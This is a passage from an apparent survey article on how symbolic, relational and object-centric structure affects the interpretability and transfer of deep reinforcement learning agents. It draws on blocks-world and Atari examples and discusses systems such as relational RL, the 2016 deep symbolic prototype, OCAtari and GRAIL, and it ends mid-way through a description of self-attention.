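# Symbolic and Relational Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning: Effects on Interpretability and Transfer

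## What relational structure means in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment (a video game, a simulated robot arm, a puzzle), receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Deep reinforcement learning does this with neural networks, and its best-known early successes were agents that learned Atari games from the screen image. Inspecting such an agent's network weights reveals little about why it acts as it does, and these agents tend to fail after what *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues, 2018) called "seemingly minor changes in the task". One line of research tries to fix both problems by giving the agent explicit structure, such as objects and relations, logical rules, programs,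 or causal models. The idea is older than deep learning, and its oldest test case, a table with toy blocks, is still in use.

### States, rewards and the Q-function

At each time step the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns a reward r and a new state s′. The standard formal model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′|s,a) of moving from s to s′ after action a, a reward function R(s,a), and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1), which makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent seeks a policy that maximizes the expected return, where the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯.

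Many methods work through the Q-function. Q(s,a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. For the best possible policy, the Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q*(s,a) = E[ R(s,a) + γ · max Q*(s′,a′) ], with the maximum over the next action a′.

Suppose block c sits on b, and b sits on a. The goal is to have every block on the table, and the agent receives a reward of 1 on reaching the goal and nothing before. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, moving b to the table once c is there has a Q-value of 1. Moving c to the table at the start has a Q-value of 0.9, because the reward is one step further away.

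DQN (deep Q-network) learns such values from pixels. The image passes through convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position, and then further layers that output one estimated Q-value per action. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared gap between the estimate and a target, r + γ max Q(s′,a′), computed from a slowly updated copy of the network. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a network that outputs action probabilities directly. The agent plays a batch of episodes, and the algorithm raises the probability of actions whose return exceeded the predicted value of the state. Rivlin, Hazan and Karpas (2020) explain in *Generalized Planning With Deep Reinforcement Learning* that PPO uses each batch for several updates. PPO also clips the objective to discourage the new policy from moving far from the one that collected the data.

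### Two ways to describe the same blocks

In blocks world, a hand moves labelled blocks one at a time. It can lift only a clear block, meaning one with nothing on top, and it can put the block on the table or on another clear block.

A propositional description of a state is a fixed list of values, one per fact. With three blocks, the list has nine true-or-false entries for what sits on what: six for the ordered pairs of blocks and three for blocks on the table. With n blocks, it has n² entries. Nothing in the list marks "c is on b" and "d is on a" as facts of the same kind, so a learner that works on it must relearn for d what it has learned about c. Adding a fourth block lengthens the list from nine entries to sixteen, which a network with nine inputs cannot accept. An image is also a flat list, of pixel values. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Golivand, Shindo and colleagues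 (2025) class DQN and PPO as methods for propositional settings and say these methods need considerable feature engineering to handle relational ones.

A relational description uses predicates, which are properties or relations with open places, such as clear(X) or on(X,Y). Capital letters are variables. Fill the places with particular objects and the result is a ground atom, such as on(c,b). A state is then the set of ground atoms that are true in it. A rule, or clause, has a head and a body, and the head holds whenever everything in the body does:

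move(X, table) ← clear(X), on(X,Y), block(Y)

In English: move any clear block that sits on another block to the table. The rule mentions no block by name.

Counting the states shows how much work this saves. Write the n blocks in a row, which can happen in n! orders. Cut the row into k towers by choosing k−1 of the n−1 gaps. Then divide by k!, since the order in which towers stand on the table makes no difference. The number of arrangements is the sum, over k from 1 to n, of

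C(n−1, k−1) · n!/k!

Three blocks have 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 possible states, five have 501, and ten have 58,941,091. A table of Q-values would need entries for every state, while the single rule above handles them all. The rule reaches the goal in exactly n−k moves because each move creates one more tower.

That goal is an easy one. Hazra and De Raedt (2023), in *Deep Explainable Relational Reinforcement Learning*, report two rules that their agent learned for placing one particular block on another:

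move(X,Y) ← top(X), on(X,Z), isFloor(Y)

move(X,Y) ← top(X), top(Y), goal_on(X,Y)

Suppose the stack is again c on b on a, and the goal is a on b. Only c is on top, so the first rule moves c to the floor, and then b. Now a and b are both on top, and the second rule puts a on b. Hazra and De Raedt also require different variables to stand for different objects. Without this condition, Z and Y in the first rule could both be the floor, and the agent could keep moving a block from the floor to the floor. The same two rules still apply if the goal becomes c on d or the number of blocks rises to ten. They can waste moves by taking apart towers unrelated to the goal, but such waste is hard to avoid. Rivlin and colleagues point out that finding a shortest plan in blocks world is NP-hard in general (no efficient method is known), whereas unstacking everything and rebuilding from the bottom always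 works and takes polynomial time.

### Relational reinforcement learning, 1998 to 2001

Sašo Džeroski and Luc De Raedt, first with Hendrik Blockeel in 1998 and then with Kurt Driessens in 2001, brought this language into reinforcement learning. They kept Q-learning and stored the Q-values in a logical regression tree. The agent plays episodes and records each state-action pair with the current estimate of its Q-value. A tree-growing algorithm then splits these examples by logical tests, so that examples in the same leaf have similar values, and each leaf holds one Q-value. To look up a Q-value, the agent runs the state and action through the tests from the root down to a leaf.

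*Learning Rules from Rewards* (2022) illustrates such a tree with Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball bouncing against a wall of bricks. For the action "right", one test checks whether the paddle or the ball is further along the horizontal axis, and another checks whether their horizontal positions are the same. The three resulting leaves give the action a high value when the paddle is left of the ball, a lower value when it is directly underneath, and the lowest when it is to the right. Because the tests don't contain specific coordinates, the same three leaves apply across the whole width of the screen.

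The 2001 blocks-world experiments covered three goals: stack everything into one tower, unstack everything, and put block a on block b. *Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) notes that each goal had its own specialised policy and that the 2001 work reported "some degree of generalization" across 3 to 10 blocks. It also calls those goals trivial compared with its own setting, where any arrangement of blocks can be the goal. That judgement comes from a competitor, but it is fair because a separate policy for each of three goals is much narrower than a general skill with blocks.

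Q-values are also hard to transfer from small problems to large ones because they encode distance to the goal. In the unstacking example with γ = 0.9, a tree grown on three blocks needs leaves at 1 and 0.9 for the useful moves. The first move on a tower of ten is worth 0.9⁸, about 0.43, and the tree has no leaf for that. It may still rank the actions correctly, but its values are wrong. Džeroski and colleagues therefore developed a variant, P-RRL, that solves small problems by Q-learning and then trains a policy on the solutions. The rule "taking a block off another block and putting it on the table is a good move" holds for towers of any height. *Inductive Policy Selection for First-Order MDPs* (2013) also prefers learning policies to learning values, but objects that both 2001 methods depended on predicates that a person had defined. Its example is above(X,Y), which holds if X is anywhere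 higher in the same tower as Y. Supplying this recursive definition gives the agent knowledge about towers that it would otherwise have to learn.

The method was not extended to images because neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each weight would alter the error. A logical test is either true or false, so a tiny change in its inputs usually alters nothing and the gradient carries no information. Payani and Fekri (2020), in *Incorporating Relational Background Knowledge into Reinforcement Learning via Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming*, identify this as the basic limitation of the older systems. Because the logic learners in those systems were not differentiable, nobody could train a vision network through them, and the relational state had to be supplied in advance. Hazra and De Raedt also describe the early, purely symbolic approaches as not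 robust to noisy data. Relational learners often make a closed-world assumption, under which any fact absent from the list counts as false. If a detector misses the block on top of b, the agent concludes that b is clear and tries to lift it.

Later work eased some of these limitations. *Fitted Q-Learning for Relational Domains* (Das, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) replaced the single tree with a boosted series of trees, each correcting the errors left by the ones before, and was designed for noisy domains. Its input was still symbolic. A 2016 proposal for deep symbolic agents took up the problem of getting symbols from pixels.

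### Three changes that travel together

Zambaldi and colleagues describe the language, the background knowledge and the assumptions of a relational learner as together forming its inductive bias, the built-in preference for some solutions over others. That is accurate, but it makes experiments hard to read. When researchers say that they added structure to an agent, they may have changed any of the following:

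- **The input.** The agent receives a list of objects with positions and types, where the comparison agent receives pixels. Someone or something else has already solved the vision problem.
- **The form of the policy.** The agent may choose only among policies of a certain shape, such as short rules, trees, or networks that apply the same function to every pair of objects.
- **Prior knowledge.** A person supplies predicates, rules, advice or a well-ordered series of training tasks.

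Golivand and colleagues change all three at once in their experiments. Their system, RAEL, uses a tool to extract objects from Atari games, turns the objects into predicates, and learns boosted relational trees. It also queries an expert about the states where its policy is least certain, with three questions in Kangaroo and five in Seaquest. The neural baseline is PPO on pixels with no expert. After 300,000 training steps, PPO scored 0 in both games, while RAEL scored 55 in Kangaroo and 110 in Seaquest.

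Other results in the same comparison give some idea of which change raised the scores. NUDGE, an earlier agent whose policy also consists of logical rules, scored 0 in Kangaroo and about 20 in Seaquest, so a logical policy was not enough by itself in so short a run. When the expert named only the preferred action, RAEL scored 51 and 40. Its Seaquest score reached 110 only when the expert also named the predicate that justified the advice, for example that the submarine should go up because oxygen was low, whatever else was on the screen. Much of the benefit in Seaquest therefore seems to come from human knowledge. This reading is shaky because Golivand and colleagues give no spread for RAEL's scores, they removed hazards such as falling coconuts and missiles from the games, and 300,000 steps is very little for a pixel network, which by their own account typically needs millions.

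Prior knowledge can also do harm. In the simple version of Kangaroo, the agent learned near-optimal policies without advice. Golivand and colleagues then added the advice "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" by inflating the Q-value of that action, and the agent began climbing down ladders to climb up them again.

Li, Jabri and colleagues (2019) ran a better-controlled comparison in *Towards Practical Multi-Object Manipulation using Relational Reinforcement Learning*, training a simulated robot arm to stack blocks. They compared an ordinary fully connected network with a relational network that passes messages between blocks. Both received the same list of block positions, orientations and velocities, so vision played no part. Only the relational network learned to stack six blocks, and only when it trained on a hand-arranged sequence of tasks that started with one block. It failed when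 trained directly on the six-block task. Success therefore depended on both the relational network and the human knowledge built into the task sequence. If the experiment had varied only one of these, the whole gain would have been attributed to that one.

### Readable agents and transferable agents

The two benefits claimed for structure need definitions of their own, because researchers often report them in one breath.

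Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas. The most important one for policies is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses much the same definition and limits the depth of decision trees to meet it. Lipton noted that a tree's simulatability can refer to its total size or to the length of a single path through it. A full binary tree with ten levels of tests contains 1,023 tests, more than anyone will hold in mind, but each decision uses only ten. A person may therefore be able to follow every individual action of a policy and still have no overview of what it will do. Lipton also denied that rules and trees are inherently interpretable. A long enough rule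 list can be harder to follow than a small neural network, which is a reason to measure simulatability with readers rather than infer it from the notation.

Lipton's related notion of decomposability requires that each input and each part of the model have an intuitive meaning. A decision tree that tests the brightness of pixel 4,017 does not meet this requirement, so some of the interpretability usually credited to the rules comes from the object list they use as input.

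Transfer here means performance on changed tasks. The usual formal model splits the state into a context c, which stays fixed for a whole episode, and everything else. In blocks world, the context might be the number of blocks and the goal. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the zero-shot version, in which the agent trains on one set of contexts and is tested on another set that shares none of them. *Explore-Go* (2024) specifies that the agent gets no fine-tuning or adaptation period, and that a context can alter the rewards or dynamics. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this class of problems zero-shot policy transfer, a term from earlier work.

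The definition does not specify how different the new contexts are from the training contexts. *Explore-Go* draws training and test tasks from the same distribution, so the test tasks are new but similar in kind. Training on four blocks and testing on forty is out-of-distribution, because four-block training can never produce a forty-block state. The distance from the training tasks also matters: after training on towers of N blocks, the robot policies of Li and colleagues could stack N+1 without further training, but their success dropped sharply beyond that.

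An agent can transfer well without being readable. Rivlin and colleagues trained a graph neural network with PPO on blocks-world problems with four blocks and tested it on problems with 5 to 100. This is possible because, as *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (2024) notes, graph networks trained on small graphs can also process larger ones. On blocks world and three of four other planning domains, following the learned policy greedily solved all but the hardest problems, with little or no search. In the fourth, Logistics, where packages share trucks and planes, the policy failed to generalise to much larger problems. Any general plan the network found for blocks exists only as weights in layers 256 units wide, with tens of thousands of weights per layer, too many for anyone to step through by hand. The agent received the state as predicates and a list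 of the legal actions at every step, so it never had to learn what a block is or when the hand may lift one.

Conversely, a policy that anyone can read may fail when the task changes. The unstacking rule from earlier in this section is one line long and correct for any number of blocks, but it takes towers apart even when the goal is to build one. Learned rules can fail in the same way. Payani and Fekri's system expresses its blocks-world policy in explicit logic, but Hazra and De Raedt observe that it does not generalise to new goals. According to *Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks*, it is also unknown whether the system can handle more blocks, because Payani and Fekri trained and tested it only on four and five.

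## From pixels to objects and symbols

Early relational learners started from a list of true facts, but a screen image contains only pixels. A program can apply rules about "ball" and "paddle" correctly even if nothing connects those words to the pixels that show them. AI researchers call this the symbol grounding problem. In *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan (2016) complained that the symbols of classical AI had meanings "parasitic on meanings in the heads of their designers", and proposed that a neural network should learn the symbols from raw data. Later hybrid agents have mostly kept the paper's design, in which a network handles perception and a symbolic component chooses the actions.

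### The 2016 proposal

Garnelo and colleagues made four criticisms of deep agents. Two are familiar, that the agents are opaque and that they fail when a task changes slightly. The others are that they need very large training sets, and so learn slowly, and that they only react, without planning, causal reasoning or analogy. The proposal sets out four principles to address these problems.

The first is conceptual abstraction. A person who has played Pong sees at once that Breakout also has a paddle and a ball. DQN can only discover similarities by slowly learning the statistics of the states, so what it learned in Pong doesn't help it learn Breakout faster. If the network instead produced a short description of each situation in terms of objects, the agent could compare situations by comparing their descriptions, and would need less data for each new game.

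Such descriptions need compositional structure, meaning parts that can be combined and recombined without limit. First-order logic, the language of predicates, variables and quantifiers, has this structure because its formulas can be any length, unlike a vector of fixed size. But in classical logic every statement is either true or false, while sensor data are uncertain. Garnelo and colleagues therefore recommended a probabilistic version of first-order logic, though their prototype doesn't include one.

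The argument for common sense priors is that no learner succeeds without assumptions. Convolutional networks already build in the assumption that the same pattern can appear anywhere in an image. The everyday world has many more regularities: it is mostly empty space, objects persist and move along continuous paths, and they take part in a few common kinds of events, such as coming into contact. Building these in leaves less to learn, but it also brings back some of the designer's knowledge that the grounding argument was meant to remove.

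The last principle, causal reasoning, addresses the complaint that deep agents only react. Garnelo and colleagues acknowledge that a Q-network draws analogies between situations, but only superficial, statistical ones. An agent with causal rules could match the causal structure of a new situation to that of an old one and also look ahead before acting.

Garnelo and colleagues acknowledge a "related set of desiderata" in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, by Brenden Lake and colleagues (published in a journal in 2017). In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) credit that work with showing that deep agents trained on Atari games cannot form multi-step sub-goals, such as acquiring certain objects while avoiding others. Lake and colleagues proposed a "Frostbite challenge", named after one of the Atari games, to test for such abilities. The game that Garnelo and colleagues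 built for their prototype requires the same abilities in a simpler form.

### How the prototype works

The agent is a plus sign that moves up, down, left or right. It gains 1 point for touching a cross and loses 1 point for touching a circle, and the touched object disappears. Two of the four variants have only circles, and the other two have both shapes. The objects are either in a fixed grid or at random positions that change with every game.

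The program first has to find the objects. Garnelo and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on 5,000 random images of game objects without labels. The tiny network has one convolutional layer, one pooling layer and the matching layers for reconstruction. Each filter in its middle layer responds to some visual feature, and the program keeps the pixels where the strongest response exceeds a threshold. Ideally, each remaining pixel represents one object. The program then compares the object's responses across all filters with those of the existing object types. If the squared difference is below a cut-off, the object joins an existing type, and otherwise the program creates a new one. The program forms types such as crosses and circles without being given them in advance, although the cut-off was an ad hoc choice.

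Next, the program must work out which object in one frame is the same as which object in the next. It scores each possible match by a weighted sum:

L = w₁ · 1/(1+d) + w₂ · T(old type, new type) + w₃ · 1/(1+ΔN)

d is the distance between the two positions, T is the learned probability that an object of the old type turns into the new type, and ΔN is the change in the number of neighbours. Type 0 means "does not exist", so appearing and disappearing also count as transitions. These weights are also ad hoc.

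The second term, the transition term, handles cases where one object takes another's place. Suppose the agent, a plus sign, steps onto a cross. The new frame has a plus sign exactly where the cross was (d = 0) and one cell from where the old plus sign was (d = 1). Proximity alone scores these matches 1 and 0.5, so it would wrongly conclude that the cross had turned into a plus sign and the agent had vanished. If the program has learned that plus signs stay plus signs and crosses never become them, the transition term adds 1 to the correct match and 0 to the other. With equal weights and equal neighbour counts, the correct match then scores 1.5 and the other scores 1.

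The program then replaces absolute positions with the positions of objects relative to one another, and records how these change between frames. It ignores pairs of objects further apart than a set distance. This reflects the locality assumption that nearby relations matter more than the layout of the whole board.

Finally, the agent learns by ordinary Q-learning, with a separate table for each pair of object types. For types i and j, the update is

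Qⁱʲ(s,a) ← Qⁱʲ(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Qⁱʲ(s′,a′) − Qⁱʲ(s,a) ]

where α is the learning rate and the state s covers only the relation between the two objects. To act, the agent looks up every pair currently in range, adds the Q-values for each action, and takes the action with the highest sum. During training it picks a different action at random 10% of the time.

To see how the addition works, suppose a cross lies two cells to the agent's right, with a circle in between. For simplicity, assume that the state is just the relative position, γ is 0.9, and each table holds the correct values for its object alone.

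| Action | Plus–cross table | Plus–circle table | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.90 | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| Up | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Down | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Left | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |

Based on the cross's table alone, the agent would move right. Adding the circle's table rules that out, so the agent picks one of the other three moves. Up or down takes it around the circle, while left brings it back to the same choice two moves later. A person can see the reason for the decision in the two columns, which is the kind of transparency Garnelo and colleagues claim for the system. They also concede that the network is shallow and that the symbolic part does very little high-level reasoning. That part has no planner, and its only causal information is which moves near which objects tend to bring reward.

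### Results on fixed and random boards

Garnelo and colleagues trained 20 agents for up to 1,000 epochs of 100 steps each. In the games with both shapes, their main measure was the percentage of collected objects that were crosses. An agent that ignores shape gets about 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on | Prototype | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random boards | Random boards | about 70% | about 50% |
| Fixed grid | Random boards | about 70% | about 50% |
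| Fixed grid | Fixed grid | about 70% | 100% |

The second row shows the transfer result, which supported the proposal because an agent that had seen only one layout coped with layouts it had never seen. The third row shows that on a board that never changes, the pixel network found a perfect policy, moving down diagonally through the crosses, but the symbolic agent did not.

DQN's failure on random boards is weaker evidence than it seems, because 1,000 epochs amount to only 100,000 steps. Garnelo and colleagues acknowledge that DQN might eventually learn the random game if trained on it. *SymDQN* (Amador and Gierasimczuk, 2025) tested a later version of DQN on a similar game with varied layouts, a 5×5 board and up to 625,000 training steps. By the end, this plain network was consuming only 10% of the negative shapes and earning 64% of the maximum score. Amador and Gierasimczuk also added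 two modules to the network, one that learns to label the shapes and one that predicts the reward for each shape. This version earned 43% of the maximum score after 50 epochs, compared with 24% for the plain network, but after 250 epochs the scores were 66% and 64%. In this game, symbols mainly made learning faster. Negative pickups fell to zero only when Amador and Gierasimczuk added a filter that discards moves with poor predicted rewards, and that filter relies on a hand-written function that computes where each move leads.

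Garnelo and colleagues suggest that the prototype stopped at 70% on the easy board because of the locality assumption. The agent treats two places on the board as the same state if they look alike within its radius, so it cannot represent "start in the middle and follow this diagonal". It can also wander into a patch of circles and stay there, because nothing outside the radius influences its movement. They accepted this limitation because a smaller state space makes training much faster.

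The short radius explains a poor route better than it explains touching circles, since the agent needs only local information to avoid a circle in the next cell. The separate tables, the other half of the locality assumption, are a likelier cause of the wrong pickups, because each reward updates every table in use. Suppose the agent steps right onto a cross while a circle sits just above its starting cell. The plus–circle table then records that moving right with a circle above is worth a point, although the circle had nothing to do with the reward. With many objects around, such false entries accumulate, and the summed values can favour a bad move.

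### Crediting the right object

d'Avila Garcez, Dutra and Alonso (2018), in *Towards Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Common Sense*, rebuilt the system and made two changes. When the agent receives a non-zero reward, it updates only the table entry for the object it is touching, the one at relative position (0,0). And when it chooses an action, it divides each object's Q-value by the squared distance to that object before adding.

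Dividing by distance matters even when every table is exactly right. For example, an agent might have one cross immediately to its left and two more to its right, each two columns away, one a row up and the other a row down. With γ = 0.9, moving left is worth 1 for the near cross and 0.66 for each far one, or 2.31 in total. Moving right is worth 0.81 for each of the three, or 2.43. The plain sum therefore sends the agent right, although taking the near cross first gives the better discounted return (2.19 against 1.90). Dividing each value by the squared distance, which is 1 for the near cross and 5 for the far ones, gives 1.26 for left and 1.13 for right, so the agent moves left.

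The game was nearly the same, with plus and minus signs as the objects. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues left out the vision stage and gave the agent the type and position of every object. After training on a fixed layout, the new agent collected almost only positive objects on random layouts, with no further learning. They compared this with 70% for the 2016 prototype and 50% for DQN, but both figures come from the 2016 paper, where the agents had to work from pixels. Their own rebuilt system without the two changes is a cleaner comparison because it also received perfect positions. It averaged 15% on the same test, partly because it collected nothing in many runs. Each change helped by itself, but only the two together gave the high scores.

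Perfect symbols were not enough. Two pieces of human knowledge raised the score: rewards come from the object the player touches, and nearby objects matter more. The object list made both easy to state, which is an advantage of the format. But the first rule holds in this game and not in many others. In a shooting game, the player scores when a missile hits a distant enemy, so the contact rule would not assign the reward to any object.

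d'Avila Garcez and colleagues also report a failure. In a small layout with one positive and one negative object, the agent learned to go up and right. They then tested it on a layout where that route ran through the negative object, and it collected that object first in every episode. In training it had never stood below a negative object and moved up, so it had no value for doing so. The agent's tables store the value of a particular move from a particular relative position, and the general idea "negative objects are bad" appears nowhere in them.

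### Where later systems get their objects

Atari games have far more varied objects than crosses and circles, and researchers have found three ways to extract them.

The most reliable way to extract objects is to read them from the game's memory. An Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, which include the positions of the moving objects. To find the relevant bytes, Delfosse and colleagues had people and trained agents play while a colour filter tracked the objects on screen, then correlated the tracked positions with the bytes. They also changed individual bytes and observed the effect on the picture. Their OCAtari package decodes the memory into a list of objects with category, position, size and colour, and it supported 44 games at publication. Reading memory is about 50 times faster than filtering the image by colour. In eight games, PPO agents that received only the coordinates of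 moving objects in the last two frames did about as well as pixel-based PPO or better. However, these agents rely on privileged access to the game's memory, and there is no equivalent for camera images.

Unsupervised detectors do start from the image. SPACE, one of the best known, divides the image into cells and estimates whether each cell contains an object, where it is, and what it looks like, while a separate part of the network models the background. SPACE learns by reconstructing the image, so it learns poorly about objects as small as a ball of a few pixels, because missing one hardly changes the reconstruction error. A later training scheme, motion and object continuity, adds two assumptions: things that move are probably objects, and the same object should get a similar encoding in successive frames. Delfosse and colleagues compared detectors on seven games by F1 score, which combines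 the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found. SPACE averaged 31.5, SPOC, which was introduced in the same paper as the later scheme, averaged 77.3, and memory reading averaged 93.9. In Tennis, the scores were 3.6, 40.2 and 99.3.

The third source is segmentation models, large networks that outline objects in photographs and videos, including images unlike those in their training data. In *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025) mark the important objects in 6 to 12 frames by hand, and a video segmentation model then follows those objects through the game. In *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a segmentation model and a tracker to label object coordinates in about 10,000 frames, then train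 a small network to predict them. An agent built on this network takes 2 milliseconds per frame in Pong, compared with 50 for one built on SPACE. This speed makes it practical to keep training the perception network while the agent learns to play.

### What detection errors cost

Most symbolic Atari agents have used objects from memory, so their scores say nothing about mistakes in perception. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, measured the difference. They followed an existing design called SCoBots, which computes relations such as distance and speed from the objects and chooses actions from those. They trained a neural policy on the relations, extracted a set of if-then rules from it, and ran everything twice, once with true objects from OCAtari and once with objects from SPACE with the motion hints. The maximum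 score is 21 in Pong and 100 in Boxing. These are the results for the settings that gave the best rules from detected objects:

| Agent | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Neural policy, true objects | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Neural policy, detected objects | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules, true objects | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Rules, detected objects | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| PPO on pixels | 16.4 | 90.3 |

The detector lowered scores only slightly in Pong, but in Boxing it lowered the rule-based agent's score by about 40 points. Grandien and colleagues call the general problem "error accumulation", in which errors from each stage of the pipeline carry over to the next. With one training run per setting and five test episodes, small differences in the table are not meaningful, but the Boxing gap is too large to dismiss.

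The detector had its best F-score in Boxing, even though the agent struggled there. In Pong, the agent coped although the detector often missed the ball. The tracker, which the detection test left out, is a likely cause of the trouble in Boxing. It matches each object to the nearest one in the previous frame, and Grandien and colleagues warn that it can fail badly when objects overlap for several frames, as two boxers at close quarters presumably do. Missed objects also make the relations ambiguous, because every relation involving a missed object is set to zero, and a distance of zero also means contact.

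To test the effect of missed detections, Zhang and colleagues blanked out object information at random with different probabilities in Boxing and Pong. The agents did better the less often this happened. They also compared their agent with the same agent without object features on 26 Atari games, after 100,000 frames of training. Scores are percentages of human performance, with random play at 0. Object features raised the average score from 148 to 186 in the 13 games where the segmentation model could find every relevant object, and from 81 to 83 in the other 13. Zhang and colleagues sorted the games themselves, but the pattern is what one would expect if the benefit comes from the objects. Their agent also keeps the raw image as a second input, which probably limits the damage when detection fails, but in Hero the object features still lowered the game score from 11,434 to 6,441.

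Luo and colleagues found that training on reward can correct some of the errors. When they froze the perception network before the agent began learning, performance fell in all five games they highlight. When they let the network keep learning, its average error in locating the objects that the policy used fell from 3.1% to 1.3% of the screen in Pong and from 12.2% to 6.7% in Enduro, a racing game. In Enduro, the error over all objects rose slightly, so the network seems to have become more accurate for the objects that helped the agent earn reward.

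A neural policy that received only the predicted coordinates scored below an ordinary pixel-based policy in six of nine games. In BeamRider, a space shooter, it scored 1,614, compared with 3,868 for the pixel-based policy. This comparison can't separate the effect of errors in the predicted coordinates from the effect of losing information that coordinates don't contain.

### Who decides what counts

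Each method leaves some decisions about objects and relations to a person.

| System | Source of the objects | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Garnelo and colleagues | Autoencoder | Cut-off for "same type", tracking weights, radius |
| d'Avila Garcez and colleagues | Given by the game | Contact rule, distance weighting |
| Delfosse and colleagues | Game memory | Which things in each game are objects |
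| Grandien and colleagues | SPACE with motion hints | Screen regions to search, number of object classes, objects per class, list of relations |
| Zhang and colleagues | Video segmentation model | Number of objects, which ones to mark |

The definition of an object can determine whether an agent is able to succeed. Delfosse and colleagues define objects as small elements that the agent can interact with, which excludes the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. The game's memory holds no information about the maze either. An agent that receives only their object list gets the ghosts' positions but must discover the walls by bumping into them. Zhang and colleagues have the same trouble with walls, so they keep the raw image. Their segmentation models also confuse identical objects.

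The choice of relations matters as much. Grandien and colleagues tested a full set, with every relation for every combination of objects, and a pruned set containing only the relations people had judged relevant to the game. In Pong, pruning raised the rule-based agent's score from 4.8 to 15.0 with true objects and from −7.6 to 14.4 with detected ones. Both gains are far larger than the 0.6 points gained by replacing detected objects with true ones in the pruned version. In Boxing, pruning lowered the score from 91.2 to 67.2 with true objects and from 51.8 to 37.8 with detected ones. The judgment of which relations matter in Boxing was apparently wrong, or at least incomplete.

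### Learning what "left of" means

Choosing a relation still leaves open what it means. A logical policy for Kangaroo, a game in which the player climbs ladders between platforms, might contain the rule

go_right(X) ← agent(X), ladder(Y), left_of(X,Y)

If left_of only compares horizontal positions, the rule will send the player towards ladders on other platforms, so "left of the ladder" has to mean left of it and on the same platform. In Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers, height doesn't matter. In Skiing, the skier has to judge which side of a gate he is on before reaching it. Programmers used to write a separate definition for every game.

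In *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026), the agent learns the definitions of relations between objects. Each relation is a small neural network that takes the horizontal and vertical offset between two objects, scaled to the screen size, and outputs a degree of truth between 0 and 1. The rules combine these degrees using differentiable operations, so the reward signal can adjust the networks through the rules.

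Reward alone cannot guarantee that the names fit. An agent could learn "left" and "right" the wrong way round and still play well. GRAIL therefore asks a large language model to write a rough definition of each relation as a short program. During training it compares the learned relation with this rough one at 49×49 offsets and adds a penalty for disagreement:

total loss = L(play) + (1 − κ·t/T) · c · L(disagreement)

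L(play) is the usual PPO-based loss, c sets the strength of the penalty, t is the current training step, and T is the last one. With κ = 1, the penalty fades to zero by the end of training, so the language model has the most influence early on, when the relations don't mean anything yet.

Shindo and colleagues first trained the rule-based policy in simplified games without enemies, with rewards only for the main goals. In Kangaroo, hand-written definitions of relations scored 3,683, and GRAIL, with Claude 4 Sonnet as the language model, scored 3,625. The language models' definitions scored only 910 and 1,112 when used unchanged, and relations learned from reward alone scored 1,280. Performance improved as GRAIL's relations diverged from the language model's definitions. In Seaquest, learning from reward alone scored 953, close to GRAIL's 981, so the language model added little there. In Skiing,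 GRAIL's "left of the flag" came to cover the area uphill of the flag, where the skier still has time to steer.

Results were more mixed in the full games, with enemies and an added neural policy. In Kangaroo, GRAIL scored highest (8,155) but reached the main goal 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 for the agent with hand-written definitions. In Seaquest, the agent with hand-written definitions scored highest but never rescued all six divers, while GRAIL, with GPT-4o as the language model, did so about once per episode.

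GRAIL learns only the meanings of the relations. The list of relations is supplied in advance, a language model writes the rules, and OCAtari reads the objects from the game's memory. Some of the learned meanings are wrong. In several runs, left_of_ladder was true for players standing near an unrelated ladder on another platform, and on_ladder was biased towards the top platform, probably because reaching the top earns such a large reward. Shindo and colleagues found these errors by plotting each relation as a heatmap over the screen. The errors weren't visible in the rules, because the name left_of_ladder stays the same whatever its network has learned.

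## Neural networks built to compute relations

The relations that GRAIL learns have names. A looser approach uses a network that compares every pair of objects or image regions and learns what the comparisons mean during training. The designer writes no predicates such as left_of, and the trained network contains no readable rules. Zambaldi and colleagues proposed this approach in 2018 to get the generalisation of relational reinforcement learning from ordinary gradient training, and they claimed that the resulting agents were also easier to interpret. The transfer results are strong on the puzzle the researchers designed but inconsistent elsewhere, and there is much less evidence for the claim about interpretability.

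### Attention over image cells

Their agent uses convolutional layers to turn the image into a grid of cells, each described by a vector of numbers, and appends each cell's horizontal and vertical position. It has no object detector, so it treats every cell as an entity, whether the cell contains half a box or bare floor.

The entities go through self-attention, the central operation of transformer networks. From each entity's vector, the network computes three others by multiplying it with learned matrices: a query, a key vector and a value. With one row per entity, these form the matrices Q, K and V, and the output is

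A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

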